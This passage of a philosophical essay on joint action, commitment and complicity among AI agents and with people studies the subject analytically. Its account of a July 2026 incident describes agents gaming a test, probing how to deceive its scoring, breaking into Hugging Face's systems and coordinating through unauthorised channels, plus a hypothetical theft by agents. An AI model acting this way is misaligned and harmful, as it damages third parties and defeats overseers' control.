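These workers are like people doing commissioned work for a client whose purpose they don't know. The orchestrator uses them as means to its goal, but unlike a tool, each worker has to figure out how to do its own task, as the translators do.

Small changes to the instructions could put the team between the two versions. Suppose each starting message added that two other agents were working on the same system, that they had the same message, and that the full plan was in a certain file. The workers could then accept the plan without reading it, which Ludwig compares to accepting a contract without reading the fine print. They would resemble Baker and Charlie, who act together without a shared intention. If the workers were started as forks, they would also have the overall goal, because each would have the orchestrator's conversation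 with the user.

### Whether a worker that can't refuse can accept

Baker and Charlie could have turned Abel down. A worker may have no such choice, because it starts running when its instructions arrive and its training leads it to follow them. One could object that such a worker can't accept a plan either, since agreeing means little if one can't refuse. Ludwig notes that prisoners of war have a role with its own rules, but their captors impose the role and enforce the rules by threat, whether or not the prisoners accept them. If this objection is right, even the workers in the first version only carry out the orchestrator's plan.

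Some workers can refuse some requests. A Claude Code teammate, for instance, can decline to shut down, but that is about ending a job rather than accepting one. Other exchanges only look like acceptance. A teammate that must plan before making changes asks the lead to approve its plan, but the software approves it immediately without the lead reviewing it.

A better reply is that people can accept a plan without choosing freely. Bratman finds it plausible that two people can act together even when one has coerced the other into the activity. *Five elements of group agency* (2023) similarly requires the members of a group agent to go along with its guidance intentionally, but not always voluntarily. A conscript who digs a trench with his unit under threat of punishment is still digging it with them. The objector can answer that the conscript could refuse and take the punishment. The threat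 works by giving him a reason to obey, whereas the worker may not have decided anything.

But an agent that can't refuse an order may still accept it. A father who can never say no to his daughter may still accept her plan to move house on Saturday. We can tell he has if he keeps the day free and asks whether she has booked a van. For Shapiro, accepting an order means making it part of one's own plans and revising whatever conflicts with it, and a worker might do this even if it would never refuse.

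The worker does need a way to respond when an order conflicts with the rest of the plan. Suppose the orchestrator orders A to restore yesterday's copy of the database, which would erase C's conversion. If A has accepted the plan, it should point out the conflict before acting, even if it would obey a repeated order. A can do this in the first version because it knows what C is doing. In the second version it can't detect the conflict, so the objection holds for that version.

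The objection is harder to answer on Gilbert's account. If A would say "yes" to any instruction, its "yes" is poor evidence that it is ready to be committed to this one.

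## Joint action between people and machines

Suppose a human programmer, Carol, takes over B's half of the booking system and works with agent A. Nobody doubts that Carol can accept a plan, refuse one or owe somebody an explanation, so any doubt about whether the two act together is a doubt about A. Philosophers and roboticists were asking about such pairs long before language-model agents existed. For example, a robot called Rackham guided visitors round the Space City museum from 2002 to 2005, and its software tracked whether the robot and the visitor were both committed to the tour. This work is relevant to A and B because it addresses the simpler question of whether even one partner in a joint action can be a machine.

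### Between a tool and a partner

In *The AI-Stance*, the philosophers Strasser and Wilby reply to two arguments for treating every machine as a mere tool. Donald Davidson held that someone who intends to pour a cup of coffee must also believe that coffee is a liquid, that people can pour liquids, and so on. On his view, a creature without a whole network of connected beliefs has no intentions. Strasser and Wilby answer that small children and some animals seem to act with others without such a network, and that children must acquire it gradually. Searle held that intentions depend on biology, and they reply that nonliving things may also be able to act.

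These replies remove reasons for excluding machines, but they don't show that any particular machine qualifies. The paper also assumes that artificial systems behave rationally only within the narrow area they were built for. That assumption fits a chess computer better than a language model, which can discuss coffee and liquids as readily as dates and servers.

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, look for a category between using a tool and fully social interaction. They consider whether future language models might be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions, where the human meets more of the usual conditions than the machine does. A parent and a two-year-old putting away toys are a familiar example. The parent keeps track of the goal, notices when the child wanders off and finds a use for whatever the child does. Carol could do the same for A by reminding it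 of their agreement after a context reset and checking that it has understood her. She would intend the joint result, while A might only pursue its own part and respond to her.

But the more Carol compensates for A's shortcomings, the more A looks like a tool, since a gardener also compensates for a mower that pulls to the left. To count as a junior participant, A would have to contribute something that Carol's steering doesn't explain, such as pointing out that some old bookings have no date.

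Franda and Sansò, in *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, object that the comparison with children fails because children and animals have emotions, which help them to connect with others. They suggest that artificial systems can act with a purpose but can't enter genuine social relations. The strength of this objection depends on what emotions contribute to acting together. A machine could have a state that brings its partner back to a game, as a child's distress brings back a parent. That would be enough if the distress matters because it has this effect, but not if it matters because the child minds being left.

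Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026), in *Incorporating Machine-Others*, explain the asymmetry differently. They start from a theory that people make sense of things partly through interactions that neither party controls. Such interactions require two autonomous participants with norms of their own. They deny that language models are autonomous, because the models depend on people for maintenance and their training objective comes from outside. A person talking to a chatbot therefore does more of the work of giving the exchange meaning.

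Cuffari and colleagues also think chatbots lack a kind of friction found in friendship. A friend who hears about the same problem for the eleventh time may get tired, worry or try to change how you see it, while a chatbot can keep the same tone. They accept that chatbots can be frustrating, but not in the way a friend is. Working with A would involve some friction, since A might report that Carol's change breaks the server. Cuffari and colleagues could reply that A has no stake in the server.

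### Minimal joint action

Minimal accounts require less of both partners. Butterfill and Pacherie (2020), in *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, build imaginary creatures step by step, much as Asarnow does. Their first creature, Alphonso, can tell what others' actions are aimed at but has no idea that others have beliefs or intentions. He finds one of his kin pushing a boulder that blocks their path, and joins in. They fall into a rhythm and rock it until it gives way. Butterfill and Pacherie say the two have a joint goal, because their actions are coordinated in a way that makes the boulder more likely to move, even though neither needs to intend that they move it together.

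Some tasks need two roles. To harvest jackfruit, one creature climbs the tree and breaks the stems while another catches the fruit. Alphonso can pick a role, act as if someone will take the other, and change his plan if nobody does. This is too risky when he hunts a dangerous pig, because he must not attack alone. But if the pig makes a loud noise, he can attack, assuming that everyone nearby will too. The noise substitutes for common knowledge, which Alphonso can't have. This method fails when there are two equally noisy pigs. Some of his descendants solve this by learning to call out towards one of them.

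Carol and A could coordinate in the same way. A failed test in a log they both check would work like the pig's noise, and A could claim a task as if Carol would do the matching one.

This arguably makes joint action too easy. In the broadest sense Butterfill and Pacherie use, two agents perform a joint action whenever their actions have a common effect, so people who unintentionally ruin a river would count. Having a joint goal is more demanding, but it still doesn't require the creatures to regard each other as partners. Some of Alphonso's descendants learn to use one another as "social tools". Butterfill and Pacherie describe some of these cases as prototypes of joint action and claim only that the substitutes work in a limited range of situations. Their account is therefore better at showing how little a pair needs to get something done together than at showing that Carol and A are partners.

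### Four kinds of interaction

The philosophers Philipp Schmidt and Sophie Loidolt classify human-machine interactions by whether the machine shares a goal with the human and whether people have foreseen everything it may do. They add a fourth kind, social partnership, which depends mainly on what the partners are.

| Kind | Shared goal | Behaviour fully foreseen | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No | Sometimes | A virus scanner pauses when the user needs the computer's memory |
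| Collaboration | Yes | Yes | A robot arm hands a mechanic parts in a fixed order |
| Cooperation | Yes | No | A rover finds its own way across an unknown planet |
| Social partnership | Not decisive | Not decisive | Two friends go for a walk together |

In the story, the rover runs on solar power but keeps taking a winding route through the shade. The scientists let it continue, and months later they discover previously unknown energy fields that make the shaded route more efficient. The rover has helped them understand something that nobody programmed into it, although the rover itself doesn't understand it.

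Schmidt and Loidolt accept that machines can take part in joint action in a weak sense, close to the one Bratman describes but without intentional action by the machine. They reserve social partnership, and words like "teammate", for conscious beings that can treat each other as more than a means. In their view, joint commitment and the we-mode both require experience. They know of no attempt to describe the we-mode in terms of information processing, and expect any such attempt to turn into a view like Bratman's. But the theory of team reasoning seems to be such an attempt, since it describes a procedure for choosing as a "we" without mentioning experience. Schmidt and Loidolt could answer that this procedure leaves out what it is like to be part of a "we", but would then need to explain why a pair can't act together in the full sense without that feeling.

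Their classification is also too coarse for language-model agents. People can't foresee everything such an agent will do, so nearly all agents that share a goal with their user fall under cooperation. An agent that helps Carol when she gets stuck is therefore in the same category as one that merely keeps out of her way.

### When a robot seems committed

People can feel that a commitment exists when nobody has made one. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Michael and Salice, 2016) adapts an example of Gilbert's in which Polly and Pam smoke together on a balcony every afternoon. They never agreed to meet, but if Polly doesn't turn up one day, she may feel that she owes Pam an explanation, and more so if the habit has lasted three years rather than three weeks. The feeling may also be stronger if Pam relies on Polly's lighter or has to climb five flights of stairs to the balcony.

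Michael and Salice therefore distinguish a commitment in the strict sense, which requires an assurance that the other party acknowledges, from a sense of commitment, which comes in degrees. It can arise when one party wants something and needs the other's contribution. For Carol and A, it could take four forms:

- Carol is motivated to do something because she believes A expects it of her.
- Carol expects A to do something because she needs it.
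- A is motivated to do something because it registers that Carol expects it.
- A expects Carol to do something because it needs her to.

They list six things that could strengthen this sense in work with robots: a good reputation, emotions (or states that do the same job), eye contact, movements that are easy to predict, close coordination and mutual support. They cite evidence that two people feel more committed when one fills buckets with sand and passes them to the other to empty than when each works alone nearby. An agent that communicates in text can't use eye contact, but it could still have a good reputation or do work that Carol's next step depends on.

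Michael and Salice also discuss the objection that robots can't commit. A commitment should hold when something more attractive comes along, but a robot always does what its program ranks highest. If the program ranks keeping commitments highest, the robot seems to keep them because of its program, not because it made them. Michael and Salice sidestep the objection by pointing out that people often act as if they were in a commitment even when they would deny that one exists. For example, Sam picks up a ball while tidying, his dog bounds over, and he feels he ought to play. Frank gets angry with his phone, as if it had betrayed him, when its battery runs out before he can look up the address of a party. Designers could use such reactions. Powell and Michael suggest in *Feeling committed to a robot* that people who feel committed to a robot may be more patient when it works badly and put more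 effort into teaching it.

Michael and Salice leave open whether people are right to see a robot as committed. The answer may depend on what kind of expectation people have of the robot. *Commitments in Human-Robot Interaction* (Fernandez Castro, Clodic and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds. If a friend who always orders beer orders something else, you may be surprised but have no complaint. If she doesn't give up her seat to an older person on the underground, you may feel entitled to reproach her. On Michael and Pacherie's view, commitments are useful because they make partners easier to predict. On Fernández Castro and Pacherie's view, commitments work by creating the second kind of expectation, which justifies a reproach if it isn't met.

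Suppose Carol expects A to warn her before it changes the date format. If A does so because it has registered that she relies on the warning, she is right about what A will do and why. Frank's anger at his phone has no such basis, since nothing in the phone took account of his party. But Carol is entitled to reproach A only if A can owe her something, and whether it can is as disputed as whether A and B can owe each other anything.

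Fernandez Castro and colleagues also describe how a robot guide like Rackham could handle a breach, though they had not yet built this into a robot. If a visitor stops following, the robot should stop, look back, and then approach to ask whether everything is all right. If the visitor calls "Wait for me!", the robot should apologise and slow down. A robot that did this would be a better partner than one that only announced at the start that it was committed to the tour.

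### What people feel

Many experiments test whether people react to a machine as they would to a human partner. The older ones often use the shared reaction-time task that Mattei cites, in which people react as if their partner's task were also their own, a tendency called the joint Simon effect. Strait, Lier and colleagues (2020), in *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot*, found the effect with a small humanoid robot in Germany, in the American Midwest and on the US-Mexico border. But Stenzel and Liepelt (2015), in *Joint Simon effects for non-human co-actors*, pointed out that earlier studies had found no effect with virtual wooden hands and a marked one with objects that merely produced events. If an object can produce the effect, finding it with a robot is poor evidence that people treat the robot as a partner. According to *Effect of virtual interactions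 through avatar agents on the joint Simon effect*, the effect's mechanism remains unclear after two decades of research.

Other experiments study the sense of joint agency, the feeling that "we did that". People tend to underestimate the time between a deliberate action of their own and its effect. If they also underestimate it for a partner's actions, researchers often take this as a sign of shared control. Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024), in *When performing actions with robots*, found this sign when they presented the humanoid robot iCub as an intentional agent, but not as a mechanical device.

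A 2026 study by Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues, *Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues*, complicates this. A hidden person controlled the robot, so it moved exactly as a human would. Participants were told in one session that a person was controlling it, and in another that it was pre-programmed. In both sessions, their time estimates were about the same for their own actions and the robot's, so human movement may be enough to produce the feeling. However, this conclusion rests on finding no difference, which is weaker evidence than finding one. Brain recordings suggested that people may disengage from the task earlier with the robot than with a person.

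*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) compared working alone, with a person and with a computer. The participants were 46 students in 23 pairs. Each student used a motorised arm to steer a cursor to one of two virtual buttons and press it, then estimated the delay before a tone sounded. In the joint conditions, the cursor stayed halfway between the two partners' positions, and the student could feel the partner's pull. The computer picked a button at random and dragged the cursor straight there, whatever the student did.

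| | Alone | With a person | With the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sense of agency, from −3 to 3 | 2.57 | 0.24 | −2.24 |
| Average estimate of a delay of 500 milliseconds | 489 | 507 | 491 |

The students felt far less in control with the computer, but their time estimates showed no overall difference between the three conditions. Relative to their own estimates when alone, students who felt in control with a human partner gave shorter estimates than those who didn't. The students who felt in control also tended to lead the movement. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that the estimates mainly reflect how well people can predict the result of their movements. If so, the estimates are a poor test of whether people feel they are acting with a partner. The low control ratings for the computer don't show how people feel about machines in general, since a person who never gave way might get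 similar ratings.

Carol will mostly give A instructions. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) studied how people experience this. Participants pressed a key to instruct a computer to act for them. Their time estimates suggested that they felt in control of the computer's immediate response but not of the final outcome. When asked directly, however, they judged that they had caused the outcome if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. Carol might likewise feel little control over A's changes to the server, but decide on reflection that she caused them.

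### What the machine contributes

The partners in these experiments were robots, a fixed program and a computer with a synthetic voice. A language model can also adapt to what a person says, so measuring its contribution matters more. Zeng and colleagues measured this contribution in their game with the baskets. When people worked from GPT-5.2's descriptions, the game revealed a failure to build on earlier rounds, which a questionnaire about feelings might miss.

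Feelings can also differ from contributions in the opposite direction. *Rethinking personhood and agency*, a 2026 article, discusses the possibility that people feel less in control as AI systems behave more like agents, even if they have as much control as before. Carol might feel that she and a talkative agent were a real team, although it ignored half of what they had agreed. She might also feel alone when working with a terse agent that caught all her mistakes.

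Researchers could separate the two by varying what Carol believes about her partner independently of what the partner does. She could work with one agent that adapts to her changes and one that doesn't, and in some sessions with each agent she could be told that a person is writing the replies. If her sense of partnership depended on what she was told and not on what the agent did, it would be little evidence about the agent.

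### When no human is in the pair

Strasser and Wilby limit their argument to interactions with people and leave interactions between pairs of machines to future research. *Artificial Joint Intentionality*, a Synthese call for papers with a July 2026 deadline, still lists the differences between human-machine and machine-machine interactions as a topic to explore.

If B takes its half of the booking system back from Carol, the minimal account still applies, because it does not require either partner to understand minds. Even Abrahamsson and colleagues' agents, which used each other's results with no evidence that they intended to coordinate, might have had a joint goal in this sense. A can also still follow the steps for handling a breach by telling B what it expects, checking whether B is doing it, and asking what is wrong if B falls behind. Researchers can look for all of this in the messages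 without knowing whether either agent feels anything.

The asymmetric account is harder to apply to A and B, because it relied on Carol to supply what A lacked. Two toddlers may play together happily, but if a parent leaves them to tidy a room, neither is likely to keep the task in mind. A and B can make up for some of each other's weaknesses, for example when A still has an agreement in its context window that B has lost. But if A lacks emotions or a stake in the result, B presumably lacks them too. A user who follows and corrects the work could be the senior partner of the whole team, though many users won't read the messages between the agents.

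Schmidt and Loidolt's categories also need adjusting, since in collaboration and cooperation a human defines the shared goal. These categories could apply to A and B if the user's goal counts as the shared goal, but the user may have set only separate tasks and left the agents to work out a common goal themselves.

The experiments on feelings have no direct equivalent for two agents, because those experiments depend on how long a delay seems to someone, and A can read the exact times in a log. If A writes that working with B felt like teamwork, A may only be repeating what people write about their colleagues. Researchers could instead measure how much A relies on B, for example by checking whether A stops testing B's work after B has kept several promises and starts again after B breaks one.

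## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves in July 2026

In most of the cases so far, a person decided that the agents would form a team. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents organised themselves, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. They cheated on a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then invited two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had told these agents to act together, so the case is a good test of what the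 philosophical accounts imply about them.

### How the group formed

On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on the test. Each had to solve its own task in a prescribed way, which was impossible for some tasks. One stuck agent noticed that others were running at the same time and left a message where they could find it, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on what had become a message board.

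Most of the agents had been given tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), only 198 of the 898 tasks were of this kind, but they made up 93% of those discussed on the board. The agents soon found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents therefore tried to find out how the scoring worked and how to deceive it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues.

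It is hard to know how well organised the agents were. Wijk and colleagues had six days and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The reading agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may make the coordination look more impressive than it was. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers can't rule out that the model misled them.

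The agents' written reasoning may also mislead, so messages that other agents read and acted on are better evidence.

### A successor and a chain of assignments

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent wrote to the agent that had started the board. The newcomer had the same task and much more of its computing budget left. It asked for the founder's notes and promised to give credit and collaborate. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over its research, and sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. The newcomer regarded the founder as its predecessor, and skipped an inspection that the founder had already done.

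The founder and the newcomer were clearly separate agents, since the founder kept running for some time and later tested another agent's results. The newcomer took over a role and its notes, much as a new head of department does, and chose a name to distinguish itself from the founder.

The successor soon became the board's main coordinator. It reasoned that it should delegate and "not own everything", and it worried about "too many duplicate efforts". It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others, and of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator. It also appointed recruiters to find agents willing to run risky experiments. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other agents took the lead and assigned their peers to "lanes".

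### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents invented rules to keep out of each other's way. An "owner" was in charge of a resource or a job, a "hold" was a request for others to wait, and a "veto" blocked a proposal. Some conventions had more than one inventor. One agent created a mailbox for replies, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. The convention spread once agents began to copy it from one another, in one case within minutes. Similar training may explain why two agents had the same idea, but agents needed contact with each other to turn the idea into a common practice.

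In one small team, only the owner of one file was supposed to change it. The file disappeared, and the owner didn't respond. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to use it, wondering whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It recalled that another member had once waited before stepping in. It then announced a countdown, and when nobody vetoed the plan, it put its copy in place. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate for taking over and said that it would make no changes itself.

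The rules didn't always work so well. Another agent announced a plan with higher stakes and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. Nobody answered in time, so the agent went ahead.

OpenAI describes similar contrasts. When a leader of the attack asked the "swarm" to hold, another agent reasoned that it had to respect this and wait for permission. Elsewhere, an agent complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. One agent had doubts about acting against a company unconnected to the test, but when a peer wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, it took this as authorisation and continued. Another agent asked the team for "consent or veto" before emailing a real person. A peer vetoed it on ethical grounds, and the email was not sent.

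On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages, though at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon 2026) compares the agents to people in a disaster who lose their usual means of communication and improvise new norms on whatever channel still works. Simon also points out that reliable identification doesn't make a group's beliefs accurate. These agents, for example, verified signatures while organising around a scoring check that didn't exist.

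### A promise and a demand

Some experiments were likely to make an agent fail its own task or end its run, but could give the others useful information. One agent promised to carry out such an experiment, reasoning that it should obey the collective. Later it tried to delay for two hours. Another agent wrote, "please honor commit", and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. It added that the first agent had no score left to lose, because that agent had already seen the answer to its task in a forbidden way.

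The agent was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but it reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and concluded, "We'll honor." It seems to have gone through with the experiment, though Wijk and colleagues did not establish this.

Other agents reacted differently to such risks. One still had a very large budget when its peers urged it to sacrifice its run. It hesitated, then agreed because its chance of success was probably close to zero anyway. Another was the first to suggest a kind of risky experiment that several others then tried. When its own run was about to end, it prepared a version of the experiment but cancelled it because it decided the risk to its task was too high.

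### Why agents joined the attack

Agents that had been on the board for some time joined in large numbers. Of the 533 that had been there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. These are the main reasons they found, and an agent could have several:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
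|---|---|
| Information about the scoring, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and others describe the motives differently. *Deviant Machines* (2026) notes that Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for the test's solutions, while OpenAI emphasises that most of them already had the right answer and wrongly thought it wasn't enough. The explanations overlap, and even an agent that led the attack had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. It hoped to find useful records and thought it could "help broader ecosystem".

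### Shared plans, large and small

On the planning view, the small team with the missing file comes closest to having a shared intention. Before restoring the file, the teammate gave the owner and the others a chance to object. The owner then adjusted its plans to fit what the teammate had done. Bratman would expect this of agents that each intend to reach a joint result through one another's plans.

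Agents also reported failures, as a joint persistent goal requires. When Hugging Face cut off the attackers, one agent found that its login details no longer worked, considered whether to update the board, and then updated it. After another agent volunteered for a dangerous experiment and fell silent, its peers warned everyone not to repeat it.

The 700 attackers as a whole are much less likely to have shared an intention in Bratman's sense. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. The board held tens of thousands of messages, so no agent could assume that the others had read a particular one, and common knowledge was limited at best. One agent acknowledged that the attack went beyond its task but continued, citing the impossibility of the task and "peers doing it". This resembles the dependence between intentions that Bratman describes, but the agent may simply have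 been following the majority, as agents did in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments.

Shapiro's account fits the large group better. Coordinators designed parts of the work so that many agents could contribute, and many agents accepted their roles. The agents only partly met Shapiro's condition about settling conflicts openly and peacefully, since one obeyed a veto but others ignored requests to pause. The attack therefore looks like several joint actions, some close-knit, within a much looser whole.

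### Whether the agents owed each other anything

The agents made promises, demanded that others keep them and asked for consent, so there is more here for Gilbert's account to explain than in most experiments. On her account, a project can be wrong and still be the object of a joint commitment, as in her example of the two thieves.

The agent that was told to honour its commitment had not simply dropped it, and it gave fairness as a reason to go ahead. This fits the idea that it owed the others something. But the demand was also based on the benefit to hundreds of agents and how little this one would have to give up, and those reasons would have been just as good if it had promised nothing. The agent with the very large budget seems to have agreed for such reasons alone. People also give such reasons when they urge a friend to keep her word, so the promise may still have made a difference.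 To find out, researchers would have to compare agents that stand to gain and lose the same amount, only some of which have made a promise.

The veto rule also leaves it unclear when silence counts as agreement. An owner that isn't reading its messages can't agree to a takeover by saying nothing, however long the countdown. Its thanks afterwards are better evidence that it accepted what the teammate had done. In the other case, hardly anyone could have read the proposal and objected within 40 seconds, so the agent technically followed the rule but gave the others no real say.

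The agent that accepted "GO" as authorisation made a different mistake, because a peer can release others from a hold it has imposed but can't permit an attack on somebody else's systems. Similarly, some of the models in Wei and colleagues' simulated office let a colleague who lacked the authority cancel a promise. An agent that can't tell who is entitled to permit what may write fluently about commitments without keeping track of what anyone owes.

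### The agents' "we"

The agents often referred to themselves as a "collective" or a "swarm", which might suggest that they were acting in Tuomela's we-mode. *When models identify as a swarm*, a blog post based on published extracts, suggests that this self-description could have spread through the board and influenced their behaviour. A reader objected that the agents may just have been exchanging favours. However, Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades and did not notice any agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. An agent about to end its run also can't expect a favour in return.

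The word "we" in the agents' reasoning is poor evidence of the we-mode. The agent with the very large budget wrote that a sacrifice would produce information "for team" but that it "forfeits our chance". The agent used "our" to mean its own chance and "team" to mean all the other agents.

Tuomela's condition of shared fate was probably not met either. Each agent had its own task and score, so one could succeed while the rest failed. A general way to cheat would have helped them all, but people who sign the same petition for lower rents can all benefit without acting in the we-mode. Wanting to help one's peers is not enough either, because that is possible in the I-mode.

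Some of the reasoning is nevertheless close to team reasoning. The agent that had promised to run the experiment compared what it would lose by doing so with the expected benefit for all, and decided to do its part in what was best overall. The agent that cancelled its own experiment, however, gave priority to its own task. Agents in the we-mode and the I-mode could therefore be on the same board, and one agent might switch between the two modes.

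A more radical possibility is that the swarm itself was the agent. *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* suggests that if we treat the swarm as a single unit, the messages on the board look more like its internal state than like communication. This fits the fact that later agents could build on work they hadn't done. It fits less well with the vetoes, the impersonation and the ignored requests, which look more like disputes between separate parties.

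### The sceptic and the effect of training

A sceptic can point out that nearly all of the 100 agents wanted information about the scoring, while only 21 gave helping others as a reason. Agents with the same problem might gather on the same board without any shared intention, like the people in Searle's park who run for shelter. The way such boards began also supports the sceptic. OpenAI found that during training an agent sometimes left notes for itself, and other agents that found the notes inferred that they could communicate this way. This is close to stigmergy, and to what happened in Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment with a shared store.

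But the July agents went well beyond that experiment. They wrote at least 24,000 messages addressed to or from particular agents, and this count probably misses many. When one agent was about to run a risky experiment, a dozen or more others offered it suggestions and improvements. Some agents ran experiments whose results they would never see, and one of them described this as altruistic. Such sacrifices are evidence against the sceptic's view, but weaker evidence when an agent believes it has already failed, as many of these did.

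The sceptic can still attribute the help to training. OpenAI trained the main model in the incident to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and believes this training led to the use of unauthorised channels. In rare cases, training had also rewarded the model for using improvised channels. This would help explain why the agents built a new board on July 8, days after OpenAI had erased an earlier one from May. The new agents couldn't read the old messages, but the model had been trained while that board existed.

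When researchers trying to reproduce the incident added a sentence telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate, the agents contacted others much more often. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) presents this as possible but crude evidence that training contributed to the real case. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a single line of configuration that listed a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it.

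Even if training explains why the agents cooperated, they may still have acted together. Parents teach their children to keep promises and take turns, and the children's games are still joint actions. It matters more whether the agents responded to one another's plans and reasons, or would have gone along with almost any message from a peer. The agent that forgot its doubts on reading "GO" supports the second interpretation. The teammate that looked for a precedent and waited for objections supports the first, as do the agents that refused to join. One of them decided "We won't" after seeing what its peers were doing to Hugging Face, which it called "clearly unethical".

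Researchers could test this by sending agents requests from a peer, some with good reasons and some with none, and comparing how often the agents comply with each kind. They would have to use a different model, because OpenAI has deactivated the one mainly responsible.

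## Complicity when several AI agents cause harm together

About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, while some others refused. If any one of the 700 had refused, the attack would very probably still have gone ahead, so each could argue that it made no difference. People make the same argument about harms that thousands cause together, and they can appeal to two plausible principles: that an individual is accountable for a harm only if their actions made a difference to it, and only for events they can control. If these principles are right, hundreds of agents can do serious harm together without any of them being accountable for it.

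### The bombing of Dresden

The philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) rejects this conclusion in *Complicitous Accountability*. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which killed tens of thousands of civilians. Some 8,000 airmen took part, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them. Kutz still holds every airman accountable for the firestorm, not only for the bombs from his own plane.

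Herlinde Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes the principle that people who intentionally participate in a wrong are accountable for what the group does, "independently of the actual difference" each one makes. To participate, an individual must have a participatory intention, which is an intention to do their part in what a group does. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, neither purchase is itself a picnic, but both friends went shopping because of the picnic. Each can later say "We had a picnic", even though only one of them bought the wine.

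Kutz thinks all collective action involves overlapping intentions of this kind. This is much less than Bratman requires, since an airman can intend to do his part in a raid without adjusting his plans to those of the other crews.

Anyone who takes part in a harm is accountable in some form, but the appropriate response depends on how the people involved are related to the harm. According to the blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the airmen who took part should respond to the harm with regret, memory and self-scrutiny, which nobody would ask of a person who was at home in Iowa.

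### Ten agents and one key

Suppose a company encrypts its customers' payment details and divides the key among ten agents, so that any eight parts are enough to rebuild it. An orchestrator with orders to steal the details asks each agent for its part and tells it why. All ten agents send their parts. The table shows what would have happened if some had refused:

| Agents that refuse | Parts sent | Theft succeeds | One more refusal would have stopped it |
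|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 9 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | No | Already stopped |

If an agent is accountable only when its participation makes a difference, nobody is accountable when all ten agents take part, but when two refuse, the other eight are all accountable. A gang could then clear its members by recruiting two more than it needs. Kutz's principle avoids this result because it makes every agent that knowingly does its part accountable whenever the theft succeeds.

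One could try to save the difference principle by counting risk. An agent that sends its part doesn't know what the other nine will do, and its part is decisive if exactly seven of them send theirs. If each does so independently with probability p, the chance of this is

36p⁷(1 − p)²

where 36 is the number of ways to choose seven agents out of nine. The chance is 17% if p is 0.9, which is a serious risk to take with other people's money. But it falls to 0.3% if p is 0.99, so agents would have less to answer for the more certain they were that everyone else would join in.

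If the ten agents are copies of one model, they won't decide independently. Given the same message, they will probably all send their parts or all refuse. No single agent then makes a difference, but a change in the model's training might have produced ten refusals. So the developer may have had control over the outcome that no agent had.

### Objections to Kutz

Some philosophers accept that the airmen are accountable but deny that this depends on their intentions alone. An action can help to cause a harm even if the harm would have happened without it. The ten agents can form 45 different groups of eight. Each agent belongs to 36 of these groups, and its part would be needed in each of them. On this view, we can hold all ten accountable and still require that an accomplice be causally involved.

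The two views differ if the orchestrator's program uses the first eight parts to arrive and ignores the rest. The last two agents then had the same aim as the others but contributed nothing to the theft. Kutz would count them as accomplices, whereas someone who requires causal involvement would say that they only tried to be. Letting them off because their messages were slow seems wrong, but so does saying that they helped. A compromise is to require only that a contribution could have helped, as the late parts would have if two of the earlier ones had been damaged.

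Kutz's principle also doesn't cover people who ruin a river without any common aim, yet we sometimes think it fair to blame them. Participatory intention is therefore at most one of several bases for accountability.

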